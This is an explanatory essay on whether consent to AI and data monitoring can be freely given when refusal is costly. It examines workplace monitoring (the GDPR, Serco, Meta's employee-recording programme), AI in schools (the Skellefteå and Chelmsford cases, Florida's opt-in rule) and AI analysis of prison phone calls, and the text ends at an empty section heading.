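The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. Under Recital 43, in the explanatory text before the regulation's articles, consent should not count where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the organisation that uses their data. The recital's main example is an organisation that is a public authority.

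The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, applied the same reasoning to employers in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). The Board thinks employees are unlikely to be able to respond freely when their employer asks to switch on workplace cameras, or even to have them fill in an assessment form. It concludes that consent "cannot and should not" be the legal basis for most uses of data at work.

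The Board allows exceptions only where an employee's answer has "no adverse consequences at all". Its example is a crew filming in part of an office. The employer asks the people who sit there whether they agree to appear in the background, and gives anyone who declines an equivalent desk elsewhere until the crew finishes. The employer learns who declined, but that hardly matters because nobody's career depends on being in the video.

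This standard is stricter than practical refusal, which allows for disadvantages that a person could reasonably bear. An insurer that paid clerks £500 a year to accept monitoring would have to argue that going without the money is not an adverse consequence of refusing.

If consent is invalid and the employer has relied on no other legal basis, the use of the data is unlawful, so collecting signed consent forms may do an employer more harm than good. According to the European Data Protection Board, even valid consent does not allow an employer to collect data that it does not need for a specified purpose.

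The Board bases its view on employees' dependence on their employer, and the discussions that Chowdhary and colleagues ran in 2023 support that view. They judged the hypothetical wellbeing tool against a standard from feminist writing, which holds that consent should be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. The GDPR does not require enthusiasm, so ticking a box indifferently may be enough. Chowdhary and colleagues concluded that better consent would need changes to workplace policies as well as to the software. They also argued that pressure undermines the data, presumably because people behave differently when they feel watched.

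Discussions with fifteen people about an imaginary tool cannot show how many employees would feel unable to refuse a real one. But the phone-search experiments by Sommers and Bohns suggest that people who only imagine a request overestimate how readily they would refuse it, so employees may find it harder to refuse a real tool than the discussions indicate.

### What an employer has to show instead

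Employers more often rely on one of the GDPR's five legal bases other than consent. They may argue that they need the data to perform the employment contract, to meet a legal duty or to pursue a "legitimate interest". An employer that relies on a legitimate interest must identify the interest, show that pursuing it requires the data, and weigh it against the interests of the people concerned. Employees can then object, and the employer must stop using the data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Health data, and biometric data that identifies people, require a further justification.

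Suppose the insurance company in the earlier example operates in Dublin and says it records claims clerks' screens to catch fraud. It would have to justify the recording whether or not the clerk had signed a consent form. A log of which files each clerk opened and changed would probably serve that purpose. Recording the whole screen would also capture private messages and bank details, so the company would need evidence that logs had failed. The attention score has no obvious connection with fraud. If the company said its real aim was to measure productivity, it would have to explain why counting completed claims was not enough.

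The "optional" stress monitor would probably be even harder to justify. A counselling service that collects no data is less intrusive, and the EU's AI Act separately bans most AI that infers employees' emotions.

The weakness of this approach is that the employer applies the test to its own plans, and a regulator may not review the result for years.

### Serco Leisure's face scans

The UK kept the GDPR in its domestic law after leaving the EU. In February 2024 the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (2024), ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres in the UK, and associated organisations to stop scanning employees' faces and fingerprints to record attendance. The scans, which Serco used to work out pay, covered more than 2,000 people at 38 sites. Serco had gone wrong despite doing its own assessments.

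Serco had not relied on consent. According to *ICO's Serco enforcement for biometric data use*, a summary of the order by the law firm Slaughter and May, the company cited the employment contract and its legitimate interests. For the biometric data, it also cited legal duties on matters such as working time and the minimum wage. Serco had found that sign-in sheets and radio-frequency ID cards were prone to error and that people misused them.

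The ICO accepted that Serco might need to record hours, but not that it needed to scan faces to do so. Serco had produced no evidence of widespread abuse of the other methods, and it had not explained why it could not discipline the people responsible instead of scanning everyone.

This reasoning would have held even if every employee had liked the scanners. Serco's spokesman told The Independent (*Serco Leisure ordered to stop using facial recognition tech on workers*) that staff had received them well and that outside lawyers had approved them. But under Serco's written procedure, the scans were compulsory and anyone who refused could face disciplinary action, so a good reception is weak evidence that employees were content.

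Serco had no opt-out policy until April 2021, according to RPC's *ICO forces Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition technology for employees*. When one employee complained, Serco referred them to a representative of the scanner supplier to ease their concerns, but still told the employee that they would have to use the system when they returned to work.

The ICO thought that better information would not have been enough. According to Slaughter and May, it believed that staff who knew of their right to object might still not have felt able to use it, given Serco's power over them. The right to object therefore has the same weakness as consent. The law firm DLA Piper points out that regulators consider how easily people can exercise their rights when they weigh a legitimate interest. An employer whose staff are afraid to object therefore has a weaker case for monitoring them, even if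 it never asked for their consent.

The ICO gave Serco three months to stop and to destroy any biometric data that the law did not require it to keep. The order protected people who had never dared to complain, but it came late. Serco said it had introduced the system nearly five years earlier and that the ICO had known about it for some of that time.

### The same signature in Illinois and Australia

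A leisure centre in Chicago could have used the same scanners with much less trouble, because Illinois lets employers require workers to consent. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to tell people in writing that it is collecting their biometric data, why, and for how long, and to get a written release. In employment, the act accepts a release that an employee signs "as a condition of employment". An employee can sue under the act if the employer didn't get a release, but not because the employer made them choose between signing and leaving.

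The Illinois release therefore serves more as a record that employees were notified than as consent. Employees get more protection from the parts of the act that apply regardless of what they sign, which bar the company from selling the data and require the company to eventually destroy it.

Australia's Fair Work Commission took nearly the opposite view in *Jeremy Lee v Superior Wood Pty Ltd* (2019). Lee was a casual worker at a Queensland sawmill that introduced fingerprint scanners for signing in and out. He kept using the paper book and proposed other methods, whose costs his employer apparently never examined. The company dismissed him in February 2018 after three warnings.

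Australian privacy law generally lets a company collect biometric data only if the person consents and the company reasonably needs the data. The commissioner who first heard the case found that Lee's colleagues had consented by registering their fingerprints and that Lee was entitled to withhold his consent. But she also held that his dismissal was fair, so he could use his right to refuse only by losing his job.

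A three-member panel overturned that decision in May 2019. It held that Superior Wood could not lawfully order Lee to hand over the data, and that any consent he gave after hearing that he faced discipline or dismissal "would likely have been vitiated by the threat". The panel reasoned that a right to consent is meaningless without a right to refuse. It was also unconvinced by the evidence that the company needed the scanners. They were convenient for payroll and might help account for people in an emergency, but the company had not considered other options. These findings appear in a later Fair Work Commission decision in the same dispute, *Jeremy Lee v Superior Wood Pty Ltd* (2020).

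After Lee won, another commissioner awarded him $24,117.08, in effect the maximum, but declined to give him his job back. One reason was that Lee had called the managing director "deceitful, and dishonest" while preparing for the hearing. Lee put his lost income at more than $72,000 and appealed again. By then the rest of the workforce was using the scanners. His colleagues presumably had the same right to refuse, but they had seen him lose his job after refusing.

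The British order did more for ordinary employees, because nobody at Serco had to risk dismissal to benefit from it. But the Australian rule can protect someone with an unusual objection even if a regulator would accept the employer's reasons.

### Meta's recording programme

Meta's employees in the United States had neither kind of protection when the company began recording their work in 2026 under a programme called the Model Capability Initiative. According to one of the April memos, quoted in Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), employees could improve the company's models "simply by doing their daily work". The models were still poor at small tasks such as choosing from dropdown menus.

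In a separate memo, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. Meta was also about to cut some 8,000 jobs, around 10% of its workforce. Many employees concluded that they were training their replacements and asked how to opt out. Heath (2026) reports in *Meta employees freak out at training their replacements* that a follow-up memo acknowledged "a lot of concern".

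Employees worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, according to Business Standard. Their petition also warned the company about possible data breaches. It had more than 1,500 signatures by early June and later passed 1,800, roughly 2% of a workforce of about 80,000, although the programme covered only employees in the United States. Employees who did not sign may still have objected, since it took courage to oppose the chief executive's project during mass redundancies.

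Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the recording at a staff meeting. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* quotes leaked audio in which he said models learn from "watching really smart people do things". He added that Meta's employees were on average significantly more intelligent than the contractors it could hire to produce such data.

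In early June, Stephane Kasriel, a Meta vice-president, announced some concessions. Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, reports that employees could now request a full exemption as well as take the 30-minute pauses. Full exemptions were only for remote workers with limited bandwidth, people who regularly handled sensitive information, and people who could not easily keep a laptop plugged in. Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash*, adds that Meta tried to reduce how much battery the software used.

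Meta halted the programme over the exposed data on 22 June, about three weeks after these concessions. According to a security notice seen by WIRED, the exposed employee data comprised 45,000 tables in the company's data warehouse and included information about performance. Bosworth told employees that the programme had not met the standards in its own privacy review. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly.

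The software also recorded people outside the programme. It captured exchanges between American employees and colleagues in Europe, which could have drawn the attention of European regulators, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). Those colleagues probably could not have paused the recording, because the software was running on someone else's laptop.

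The programme was still suspended in mid-September. Business Standard reports that Meta has not explained how it used the data or whether any of it trained a model. Employees had won a pause button and some exemptions by protesting, but the recording stopped only after a security failure of the kind they had warned about.

### Did the June offer make refusal practical?

The four questions about practical refusal show how little the June offer changed for most employees.

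Employees could easily pause the recording, but a single pause did not amount to refusing it. Avoiding all recording during an eight-hour day would have taken 16 pauses, if the software allowed that many. An exemption would have been a real refusal, but the listed grounds concerned bandwidth, batteries and sensitive work, so employees who simply did not want to train Meta's models did not qualify.

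A comparable alternative should have been easy to provide, because employees could do the same job for the same pay without the recording. Meta showed this was possible by exempting people who worked too far from a charger. It could also have paid volunteers or contractors. Zuckerberg may be right that contractors would produce worse data, but that justifies offering employees more money to take part, not removing their choice.

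People who asked for an exemption had to identify themselves and presumably give a reason. Pauses would probably have left gaps in the recordings too. Meta promised not to use the data in performance reviews, and may have meant it, but employees who had just watched thousands of colleagues lose their jobs had little reason to test it. University researchers in a similar position would keep the names of people who refused from anyone with power over those people.

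The offer also seems to have done nothing about recordings Meta had already made. Neither Tolomia nor Toohey mentions any way to have them deleted.

Employees could still use the pause to keep some activities, such as booking a personal appointment, out of Meta's records, but the company decided whether to record employees at all.

European law would have required more of Meta. The company did not need the recordings to employ or pay anyone. It could have claimed a legitimate interest in building better models, but it would have had to explain why recording only volunteers would not be enough and why its interest outweighed the risk to employees' passwords and private messages. If it could not, it would have needed consent. A revived, "optional" programme in Europe would then have to meet the Board's standard of no adverse consequences at all, which is hard while managers can see who joined.

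### The employers' case

Employers have good reasons to refuse opt-outs from some kinds of monitoring, most clearly for security. If employees could opt out of the log that shows who copied customer files, anyone planning to steal those files would opt out. Safety can also justify refusing opt-outs, since a list of who is in a burning building is not much use if it leaves out the people who opted out.

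The UK government's consultation on workplace monitoring, *Make Work Pay* (2026), adds that monitoring can make performance tracking more consistent, reveal training needs, expose misconduct and help a company comply with regulations. Much of this would not work if only volunteers took part.

These arguments do not depend on consent, so they are stronger than European law's distrust of consent might suggest. They rest on the employer's need for the data, which the employer can try to prove. Each argument supports only the monitoring that serves its purpose. A security log may be justified, but that does not entitle the employer to use it to set bonuses. At Superior Wood, a paper book already recorded who was on site, though it was harder to find in an emergency.

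The argument from training needs is weaker. An insurer that wants to know which forms confuse its clerks can count errors by team, without names. It may need individual data to coach one clerk, but the clerk might freely accept coaching if the results stayed out of the performance review.

Employers can also point to the contract, since someone who takes a job agrees to follow reasonable instructions, usually on the employer's equipment and in paid time. An applicant who learns about the monitoring before accepting at least had a chance to look elsewhere. But this argument is often weaker than employers hope. Lee's contract required him to follow the company's policies, and the Fair Work Commission read that as covering only those in place when he signed it. The employer introduced the scanner policy about three years later, so it bound him only if it was a lawful and reasonable instruction.

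In Europe, putting consent into the contract does not help much, because the European Data Protection Board presumes that people have not freely agreed to non-negotiable terms. An employer may use data that it needs to carry out the contract, but this permission is narrow. In the Serco case, for example, paying a lifeguard correctly required a record of hours, but an ID card could provide it.

Heavy monitoring may also be bad for employers. The UK government links excessive monitoring to lower motivation, higher staff turnover and more conflict. Some of the causation may run the other way, since employers that already get on badly with their staff have more reason to monitor them.

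Nobody knows exactly how common workplace monitoring is. In a 2025 survey of UK managers, one in three organisations monitored employees' digital activity, compared with one in five in ICO research from 2023. The increase is uncertain because these were different surveys. Other estimates range from 20% to 85%. Much monitoring software does not use AI.

The consultation ran from 8 July to 30 September 2026 and asked whether Great Britain needs new rules. The government had already committed to requiring employers to negotiate new workplace surveillance technology with unions or elected staff representatives, "with a view to agreement". That would let employees object as a group, so a nervous employee would not have to object alone.

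## What happens to consent when a school requires an AI system?

It is harder for a pupil to avoid a school's AI system than for an employee to avoid monitoring at work, because the employee can at least look for another job. Children must attend school by law, and few families would move house or pay for a private school to avoid one piece of software. Many pupils are also too young to consent for themselves, so schools usually ask a parent.

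### What does a parent's permission add?

Consent has to be informed, competent and voluntary, and involving a parent helps mostly with the first two. A father can read and weigh up a privacy notice in a way his eight-year-old daughter cannot. He is also under less pressure than she is, because the teacher does not mark his work. But he knows that his daughter will face any consequences in class if he refuses, so he is still under some pressure to agree.

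Suppose a girl's class practises arithmetic on an AI tutor twice a week, and her father would rather the company did not record her mistakes. If he refuses consent, she fills in a worksheet at the back of the room while the others get instant feedback. The teacher may not mark the worksheet until the weekend, and her classmates will probably ask why she has no tablet. He may sign the consent form just to spare her that, even though nobody has threatened him and the form is clear.

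Parents and children can also want different things. A mother may welcome software that reports her teenage son's searches, while he would object strongly. US rules for research on children generally require both a parent's permission and the "assent" of any child able to give it, and silence does not count as assent. In England and Wales, the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 gives pupils a firmer veto over the use of their biometric data. A school needs a parent's written consent, but a pupil under 18 can refuse even if both parents agree, and the school must then offer a reasonable alternative.

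### Face recognition in Skellefteå and Chelmsford

In autumn 2018, an upper-secondary school in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, tried using cameras and face recognition to take attendance. The trial covered 22 pupils and lasted about three weeks. The local authority hoped to save time, as it estimated that teachers spent about 17,000 hours a year on attendance. It had asked for consent, and pupils could decline.

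The Swedish data protection authority fined the municipality 200,000 kronor (about €20,000) in August 2019, the country's first fine under the GDPR. It held that the consent was invalid because pupils depend on their school for grades and future opportunities. It also found that the school could have taken attendance less intrusively, so better consent forms would not have made the scheme lawful. The municipality had not properly assessed the risks or consulted the authority beforehand.

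In July 2024 the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, reprimanded Chelmer Valley High School in Chelmsford, which has about 1,200 pupils aged 11 to 18, over its use of face recognition to take lunch payments. The school had started using the system in March 2023. It sent parents a letter with a slip to return if they did not want their child to take part, and until November 2023 it treated a missing slip as consent.

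The ICO objected that consent requires a positive act. It added that most of the pupils were old enough to decide for themselves, so offering the opt-out to their parents deprived the pupils of their rights. The school had also failed to assess the risks before it started using the system, or to consult its data protection officer, parents or pupils.

The ICO mainly criticised how Chelmer Valley had asked for consent, and said it did not want to deter other schools from new technology. The Swedish authority thought that asking could not work at all. In Skellefteå, the teacher taking the ordinary register would know exactly which pupils had declined. Otherwise the authority's view would seem strict, because using the ordinary register did not disadvantage pupils. In a canteen, a card or PIN at the same till would work just as well, and nobody's grade depends on how they pay for lunch. Consent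 could probably work there if the school asked the pupils and those using cards did not have to queue longer.

### A webcam in a student's bedroom

Most university students are adults and can consent for themselves, but their university controls their marks. Many universities record students through their webcams during remote exams, and often use software that flags unusual movements or sounds as possible cheating. A student who refuses may be unable to sit the exam.

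In February 2021 Aaron Ogletree, a chemistry student at Cleveland State University in Ohio, was due to take a test at home. About two hours before it, the university told him that a proctor would ask to see his room. He replied that he had confidential documents there and could not put them away in time, but he scanned the room anyway when the proctor asked. The scan took less than a minute, but other students could see it and the university's contractor kept a recording.

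In *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (2022), a federal judge held that the scan was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by public bodies. The university argued that nobody had coerced Ogletree. The judge accepted that the university had a legitimate interest in preventing cheating, but pointed out that it had other ways to prevent it and left the use of scans to individual instructors. Ogletree also had little practical choice but to take the test at home during the pandemic.

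The court followed its August ruling with an injunction in December 2022. The ruling has limited reach because a trial court's decision does not bind other courts and the Fourth Amendment does not apply to private universities. The case was also about showing a room to a proctor, so the court did not decide whether a university may use software to judge a student's eye movements.

### Florida asks parents to opt in

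Florida has gone further than most places in trying to make refusal practical. WLRN's *Florida approves statewide AI rules for K-12 schools and colleges* (2026) reports that the State Board of Education approved a rule on 16 September 2026 covering public school districts and charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. The districts and charter schools must adopt matching policies by 1 July 2027.

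The Florida Department of Education's *Internet Safety Policy*, as put to the board, requires schools to notify parents in plain language when they approve an "artificial intelligence instructional tool". The term means generative AI that a school makes available to pupils for purposes such as tutoring, practice or feedback. The notice must name the tool, the grades and subjects that will use it, and how pupils will interact with it. If pupils will use the tool directly, parents must be able to opt their child in. The school must also tell parents about a non-AI alternative that is "substantively comparable in instructional quality and access".

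The choice of opt-in matters because, under an opt-out, a parent who missed an email would have agreed by default, as at Chelmer Valley. An amendment to a state AI bill would have given parents an opt-out (Florida Senate's *Senator Amendment, Bill No. CS for SB 482* (2026)), but the legislature had failed to pass the bill earlier in the year, as WGCU's *New requirement given to Florida's schools* (2026) reports.

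The alternative resembles what US research guidance recommends for students who decline a study, and it addresses the father's worry about worse teaching. But comparable quality and access do not guarantee comparable effort. The rule also does not ban penalising pupils who do not opt in, so a district would need to add that pupils can earn the same marks either way.

Researchers keep refusals secret, but schools would find this harder because a teacher has to know which pupils may open the tutor, and classmates will see who has refused. One partial remedy is to split the class into two groups in every lesson and have them swap between the tutor and other work. The daughter could then always join the group without tablets.

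The rule gives pupils no say, even at 17, and has no procedure for parents who want to withdraw their consent later. Schools must ensure that tools keep records of pupils' interactions for at least 30 days so that parents can see them, but the rule sets no maximum and does not require deletion when a child stops using the tool.

### Who prepares the other lesson?

The rule provides no money for the alternative and does not assign anyone to produce it. Much of the work will probably fall to teachers. Before the vote, Andrew Spar, president of the Florida Education Association, a teachers' union, supported rules on AI but did not want educators to be given extra work without extra support (Waagmeester, 2026, *DeSantis administration moving to regulate AI from Pre-K to PhD*).

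If 10% of parents do not opt in and their children are spread randomly across classes of 25, about 93% of classes will include at least one of them (1 − 0.9²⁵). Even if only 2% do not opt in, about 40% of classes will. Most teachers who use a popular tool would therefore sometimes need two versions of a lesson, often for just two or three pupils.

WFTV's *Florida approves new AI rules for classrooms* (2026) notes that opt-in could be difficult once a tool is part of a class assignment. Some teachers may find it easier to drop the tool. That would suit the father, but a few refusals would then decide the matter for 22 other families. Other teachers may offer a photocopied worksheet as a comparable alternative, even if pupils learn less from it. A district could reduce both problems by preparing the alternative centrally before it approves the tool, and by checking whether pupils who use the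 alternative learn as much.

The state may not notice problems with consent, because districts have to report which tools they use, how often and for how long, but not how many parents declined. A refusal rate for each tool would be easy to collect and could reveal a product that parents distrust, or a school where hardly anyone dares to refuse.

### Tools that teachers use on pupils' work

The definition of an instructional tool leaves a larger gap. It excludes AI that does not interact with pupils, and AI used for "analyzing, classifying, predicting, detecting" or optimising decisions. The father can stop his daughter from drafting an essay with a chatbot, but the opt-in gives him no way to stop a teacher from running her essay through software that looks for signs of chatbot writing. The opt-in also does not cover software that predicts which pupils will fail, or the face scans in Skellefteå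 and Chelmsford.

Pupils, like call-centre agents, cannot avoid these systems by declining to use them, and a wrong accusation of cheating could do more harm than a mediocre tutor. Letting pupils opt out of cheating detection would defeat its purpose, as it would with an employer's security logs. That is a reason to test the software and let pupils appeal.

Parents cannot waive some of the rule's protections. Schools may not deploy AI that simulates friendship or is meant to meet pupils' emotional needs, and instructional tools may not exploit pupils' data commercially to train AI models. The rule also bans "undisclosed" behaviour monitoring in these tools, but that wording does not rule out monitoring that the school announces. Districts must review whether the tools improve learning, but may approve one that has no independent evaluation, so a parent may have to decide without any evidence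 that the tool works.

The Florida Department of Education's parallel rule for state colleges, *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Policies in Florida College System Institutions*, gives students much less protection. It requires colleges to notify the parents of enrolled minors who will use an AI tool directly, but it includes no opt-in or alternative for those minors or for adult students. A 16-year-old taking a college course could therefore lose a choice that they would have had at a school.

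### Los Angeles and New York remove the choice

On 2 September 2026, the two largest US school districts instead announced restrictions on generative AI for the 2026–27 school year. Parents in either city cannot opt their child back in for general classroom use, and a child whose parents dislike AI does not stand out.

The Los Angeles school district blocked generative AI for all of its roughly 378,000 students, but only on district-issued laptops and tablets. Before the change, students aged 13 or over could use approved tools after a lesson on digital citizenship (Merod, 2026, *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*). The decision surprised even school board members. Officials told them it would last until further notice (Education Week, 2026). A board committee on AI is due to meet until April 2027.

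New York City bans student-facing generative AI from classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade, which ends at about age 14. The ban affects nearly 600,000 children. In high schools, up to 50,000 students can take part in five pilots, with a maximum of five classes per school, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The pilots allow only limited use. For example, students may use Quill, which supports reading and writing, for at most 15 minutes a week.

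New York City also restricts uses of AI that Florida's opt-in does not cover. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* allows staff to use AI to plan lessons but not to grade work, monitor behaviour, or decide matters such as placement and graduation. These limits protect pupils who would never learn that software had assessed them. But the published policy offers only guidance to families in the high school pilots, and mentions no opt-in or non-AI alternative. A 15-year-old in a pilot class may therefore have less choice than a Florida pupil of the same age.

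The Los Angeles block on AI also involves monitoring students. According to an official quoted in Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, the filtering software, Lightspeed, can record students' screen time and app use "to the second". The district plans to share this information with parents, teachers and the board. Students had no say over AI and have none over the filter, which some may mind more.

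### Can a school keep AI out?

Generative AI is now part of many products, including search engines, translation apps and presentation software. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, says that switching it off for whole schools may be impossible. Google's search page shows AI summaries by default, so Los Angeles told students not to interact with them, but a child cannot easily ignore an answer at the top of the page. School bans on AI probably mainly keep out chatbots that write essays or solve problems for students.

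According to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York followed in January 2023, but by that August both districts were moving towards allowing it. Parents and teachers are much better organised now, so it would be harder for the districts to quietly reverse the new moratoriums.

Banning AI on school devices also doesn't stop students from using it for homework on a personal laptop, which Los Angeles can prevent only if they sign in with a district profile. Students with their own laptop and a paid subscription keep their access, while those whose only computer comes from the district lose it. This unequal access is the most serious objection to the Los Angeles approach, though nobody has yet measured how much it affects learning.

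Florida's approach may produce a different inequality, because children whose parents are too busy to reply or cannot read the notice will go without the tool by default. In the university mathematics course described earlier, about half the students did not opt in to a study that offered an AI tutor. Parents may respond differently, but a school that assumes silence means considered refusal will sometimes be wrong. Schools can reduce the harm from that mistake by offering a good alternative to the tool and by phoning parents in their own language.

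### What would pupils lose?

Some educators worry about the children who gain most from the technology. Janice Jackson, who used to run Chicago's public schools, told Walker (2026), in *A growing movement wants AI out of schools*, that it has many benefits for students with special needs and those learning English. New York's policy exempts assistive technology for disabled students and keeps necessary tools available to English learners. A ban without such exceptions would be hard to defend, because students who rely on AI software to read or communicate may be unable to take part in lessons without it.

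For other pupils, the evidence is mixed. Walker notes that some studies find personalised AI tutors improve learning, while other research links AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking. In a poll she cites, 55% of teachers said students mostly use AI as a shortcut to avoid work. The poll measures teachers' impressions, and teachers may notice copied essays more readily than students who quietly learn with AI's help. The university trial by Li and colleagues is weak evidence about what an eight-year-old would lose from a year without a chatbot.

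Fortune (2026) reports that supporters of AI expect even a one-year pause to harm students, while a coalition of more than 250 doctors, child development experts and advocacy groups had wanted a five-year pause. A year seems reasonable for young children if the city uses it to learn more. But New York may not learn much from its pilots. High schools apply to join them, so the participating classes may differ from the rest in ways that affect results, and the city describes its evaluation plan as "limited". If more schools apply than the city can accept, choosing among them by lottery would make the comparison far more informative.

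District-wide restrictions can also influence developers in a way that one family's refusal cannot. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigns for caution about AI, told Klein that such restrictions can push companies to remove their products' worst features. By November 2026, Google was allowing schools to disable its AI, according to WFTV's *Educators face pushback over classroom AI use as grades drop* (2026). The bans may not have caused that change, but a company has more reason to build an off switch for a district with 378,000 students than for one family.

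## What happens to consent when a prison uses AI?

A prisoner who objects to a monitored phone can only stop calling, whereas a parent in Florida can keep a child off an AI tutor. "You give consent by being there," one former prisoner told Eiger and colleagues for their 2026 study of prison technology around Puget Sound. The study drew on four focus groups and five individual interviews with former prisoners and relatives.

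Eiger and colleagues recruited participants through advocacy organisations and then through those participants' contacts, and did not interview prison staff or the companies. This is a reason for some caution about participants' guesses as to why officers blocked things. Their account of consent is easier to trust, because everyone who used the system faced the same terms.

Those terms were also hard to know in advance. One woman's email asking her husband to call was rejected as obscene. Staff rejected a prisoner's own legal work because it was "too much text to review". Another participant lost contact with their family and learned they could not appeal. Senders pay for each message even if staff block it, as Eiger explains in UW News' *Why the technology used by incarcerated people is 'inefficient, unusable, frustrating'* (2026).

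### Training a model on recorded calls

In 2023, the prison phone company Securus began building AI tools from its database of recorded calls. It developed one model from seven years of calls in Texas prisons, according to Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring*. By late 2025, Securus had also been piloting a broader model for about a year. The technology can check phone and video calls, text messages and emails for signs of planned crimes, and human agents decide what to do about anything it flags.

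Prisoners know that Securus records their calls, but they probably don't know that it may train AI on them. Staff who play back a recording learn about the people on that call, whereas a model trained on it is used to help judge other people's calls for as long as the company sells the model. The warning that calls are recorded could not have covered training for many of the Texas calls, because prisoners must have made them before Securus started the project.

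If Securus added a sentence about AI training to its recorded warning, callers would be better informed but would still have no other way to phone home. An opt-out from training would be more useful. The usual security objection to opt-outs is that prisoners could use unmonitored calls to arrange smuggling, but this hardly applies to training, because Securus would still monitor every call and would only leave the opted-out calls out of its next model. Securus might reply that its model would learn less if people with something to hide opted out. That is possible, but the company could pay volunteers or use recordings from criminal cases. It would also have to keep prison staff from learning who had opted out, since they might treat the choice as suspicious.

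### What the monitoring is supposed to achieve

Prisons have good reasons to monitor some calls, since prisoners can use them to arrange drug smuggling or threaten witnesses. Securus's president, Kevin Elder, told MIT Technology Review that the model could detect "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated", so that staff can act earlier. The company says the tool works in real time, according to Scripps News.

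Securus does not appear to have published any test of how often the model is right. It also refuses to say where the pilot is running, which makes it hard for others to check. Eiger and colleagues call for research on whether censoring prisoners' messages prevents crime.

When software checks every call, even a low error rate can produce many false flags. In a year-long pilot in Suffolk County, New York, in 2021, the rival system Verus monitored 2.5 million calls. Suppose that one call in 1,000 contained a real criminal plan, and that a tool caught 90% of those calls and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. It would flag about 27,200 calls, or 75 a day, and more than nine in ten of them would be innocent. These error rates are invented, but a company would need much better ones before a flag was strong evidence of a criminal plan.

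Human review should stop some of those mistakes from leading to punishment, but the reviewers would spend most of their time listening to innocent conversations that nobody would otherwise have played back. Some flags also raise doubts about what the software is meant to detect. Verus flagged conversations that included the Spanish word for "lawyer", and others about covering up COVID-19 in detention facilities. A prison may want to know about such complaints, but they are not crimes.

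### The people on the other end

Every call includes someone besides the prisoner, so perhaps half the speech in Securus's recordings comes from people who are not in custody. A sister who dislikes the monitoring can hang up, but then her brother loses the call. A young child who talks to a parent in prison cannot give valid consent. One former prisoner, who spoke to Eiger and colleagues, had been terrified that their sons would forget them, and few parents would give up calls because they objected to the monitoring.

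Prisoners have a right to speak to their lawyers in confidence, and a prisoner who wants to challenge the monitoring will probably need a lawyer to do it. In 2018 Securus faced a lawsuit over stored location data and recordings, including calls between prisoners and their lawyers. The company settled, and the facility renewed its contract. If confidential calls enter a training set, deleting the recordings later may not remove their influence on the model.

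Newer products can also identify the people on a call. In July 2026 LEO Technologies, the Texas company behind Verus, launched a version that recognises voices. The company wants to catch prisoners who call using someone else's personal identification number, which could protect prisoners whom others force to hand over their numbers. But *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers* (Stan, 2026) points out that LEO's product page also invites agencies to upload any voice sample and search all conversations for a match. The page offers to identify people "even when they don't want to be identified". LEO promises that qualified staff will review every finding. This may prevent mistaken matches, but it doesn't protect a relative who is correctly identified and never agreed to be searchable.

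US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is considering something similar for immigration detainees. *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees* (Manríquez, 2026) reports that the agency wants to build voice profiles from calls it has already recorded, including the voices of people outside detention. *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers* (Kimery, 2026) adds that the system would combine voices with video and detention records to reconstruct what detainees did. In October 2026, ICE was still only requesting information from possible suppliers. When one supplier asked how long ICE would keep the voice profiles, the agency replied that it had not specified a period. People who answered a call years ago can no longer refuse by hanging up, so a limit on keeping and reusing recordings would protect them better than another warning.

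### Who pays to be monitored?

Bianca Tylek, who runs the prisoners' rights group Worth Rises, objects that Securus does not pay prisoners for their data and is "actually charging them while collecting their data". Families often pay too. Eiger told UW News that one in three families with a relative in prison goes into debt to keep in touch.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which caps the price of these calls, has made it easier to pass on the cost of surveillance. Its 2024 rules set the caps without counting some security costs. The FCC's *Incarcerated People's Communication Services; Implementation of the Martha Wright-Reed Act* (2025) counts all the safety and security costs that companies reported, and lets prisons and jails recover up to two cents a minute for their own costs. Companies have had to comply since 6 April 2026.

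Prison Phone Justice reports that the cap on phone rates in state prisons rose from 6 cents a minute to 11. A 15-minute call at the new cap costs $1.65, or about eight hours' pay at the prison wages that Eiger and colleagues' participants described. Worth Rises estimates that families will pay $215 million more a year than under the 2024 rates, according to Equal Justice Initiative's *FCC Raises Phone Rate Caps, Increasing Burden on Poor Families*.

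FCC chair Brendan Carr argued that the lower caps would have made calls unprofitable, leaving prisoners with fewer of them. Prison Policy Initiative objects in *Bowing to pressure from jails and companies, FCC raises phone rate caps* that neither the companies nor the FCC has published data to support this. A federal appeals court upheld most of the 2024 rules in October 2026, but the FCC had already repealed many of them. The same court will consider the higher rates and the security costs separately, and the campaign group UCC Media Justice expects arguments in 2027.

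Six states pay for all calls from their prisons. Calls more than doubled when Massachusetts made them free, and call minutes in New York rose by 45% in the first month, according to Criminal Legal News' *FCC head changes his mind making inmates calls pricier*. The increases probably reflect calls that families could not afford before, so they are not evidence that prisoners accept the monitoring. Free calls remove an unfair cost, but they also give the company more conversations to record.

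### The same recordings in a university study

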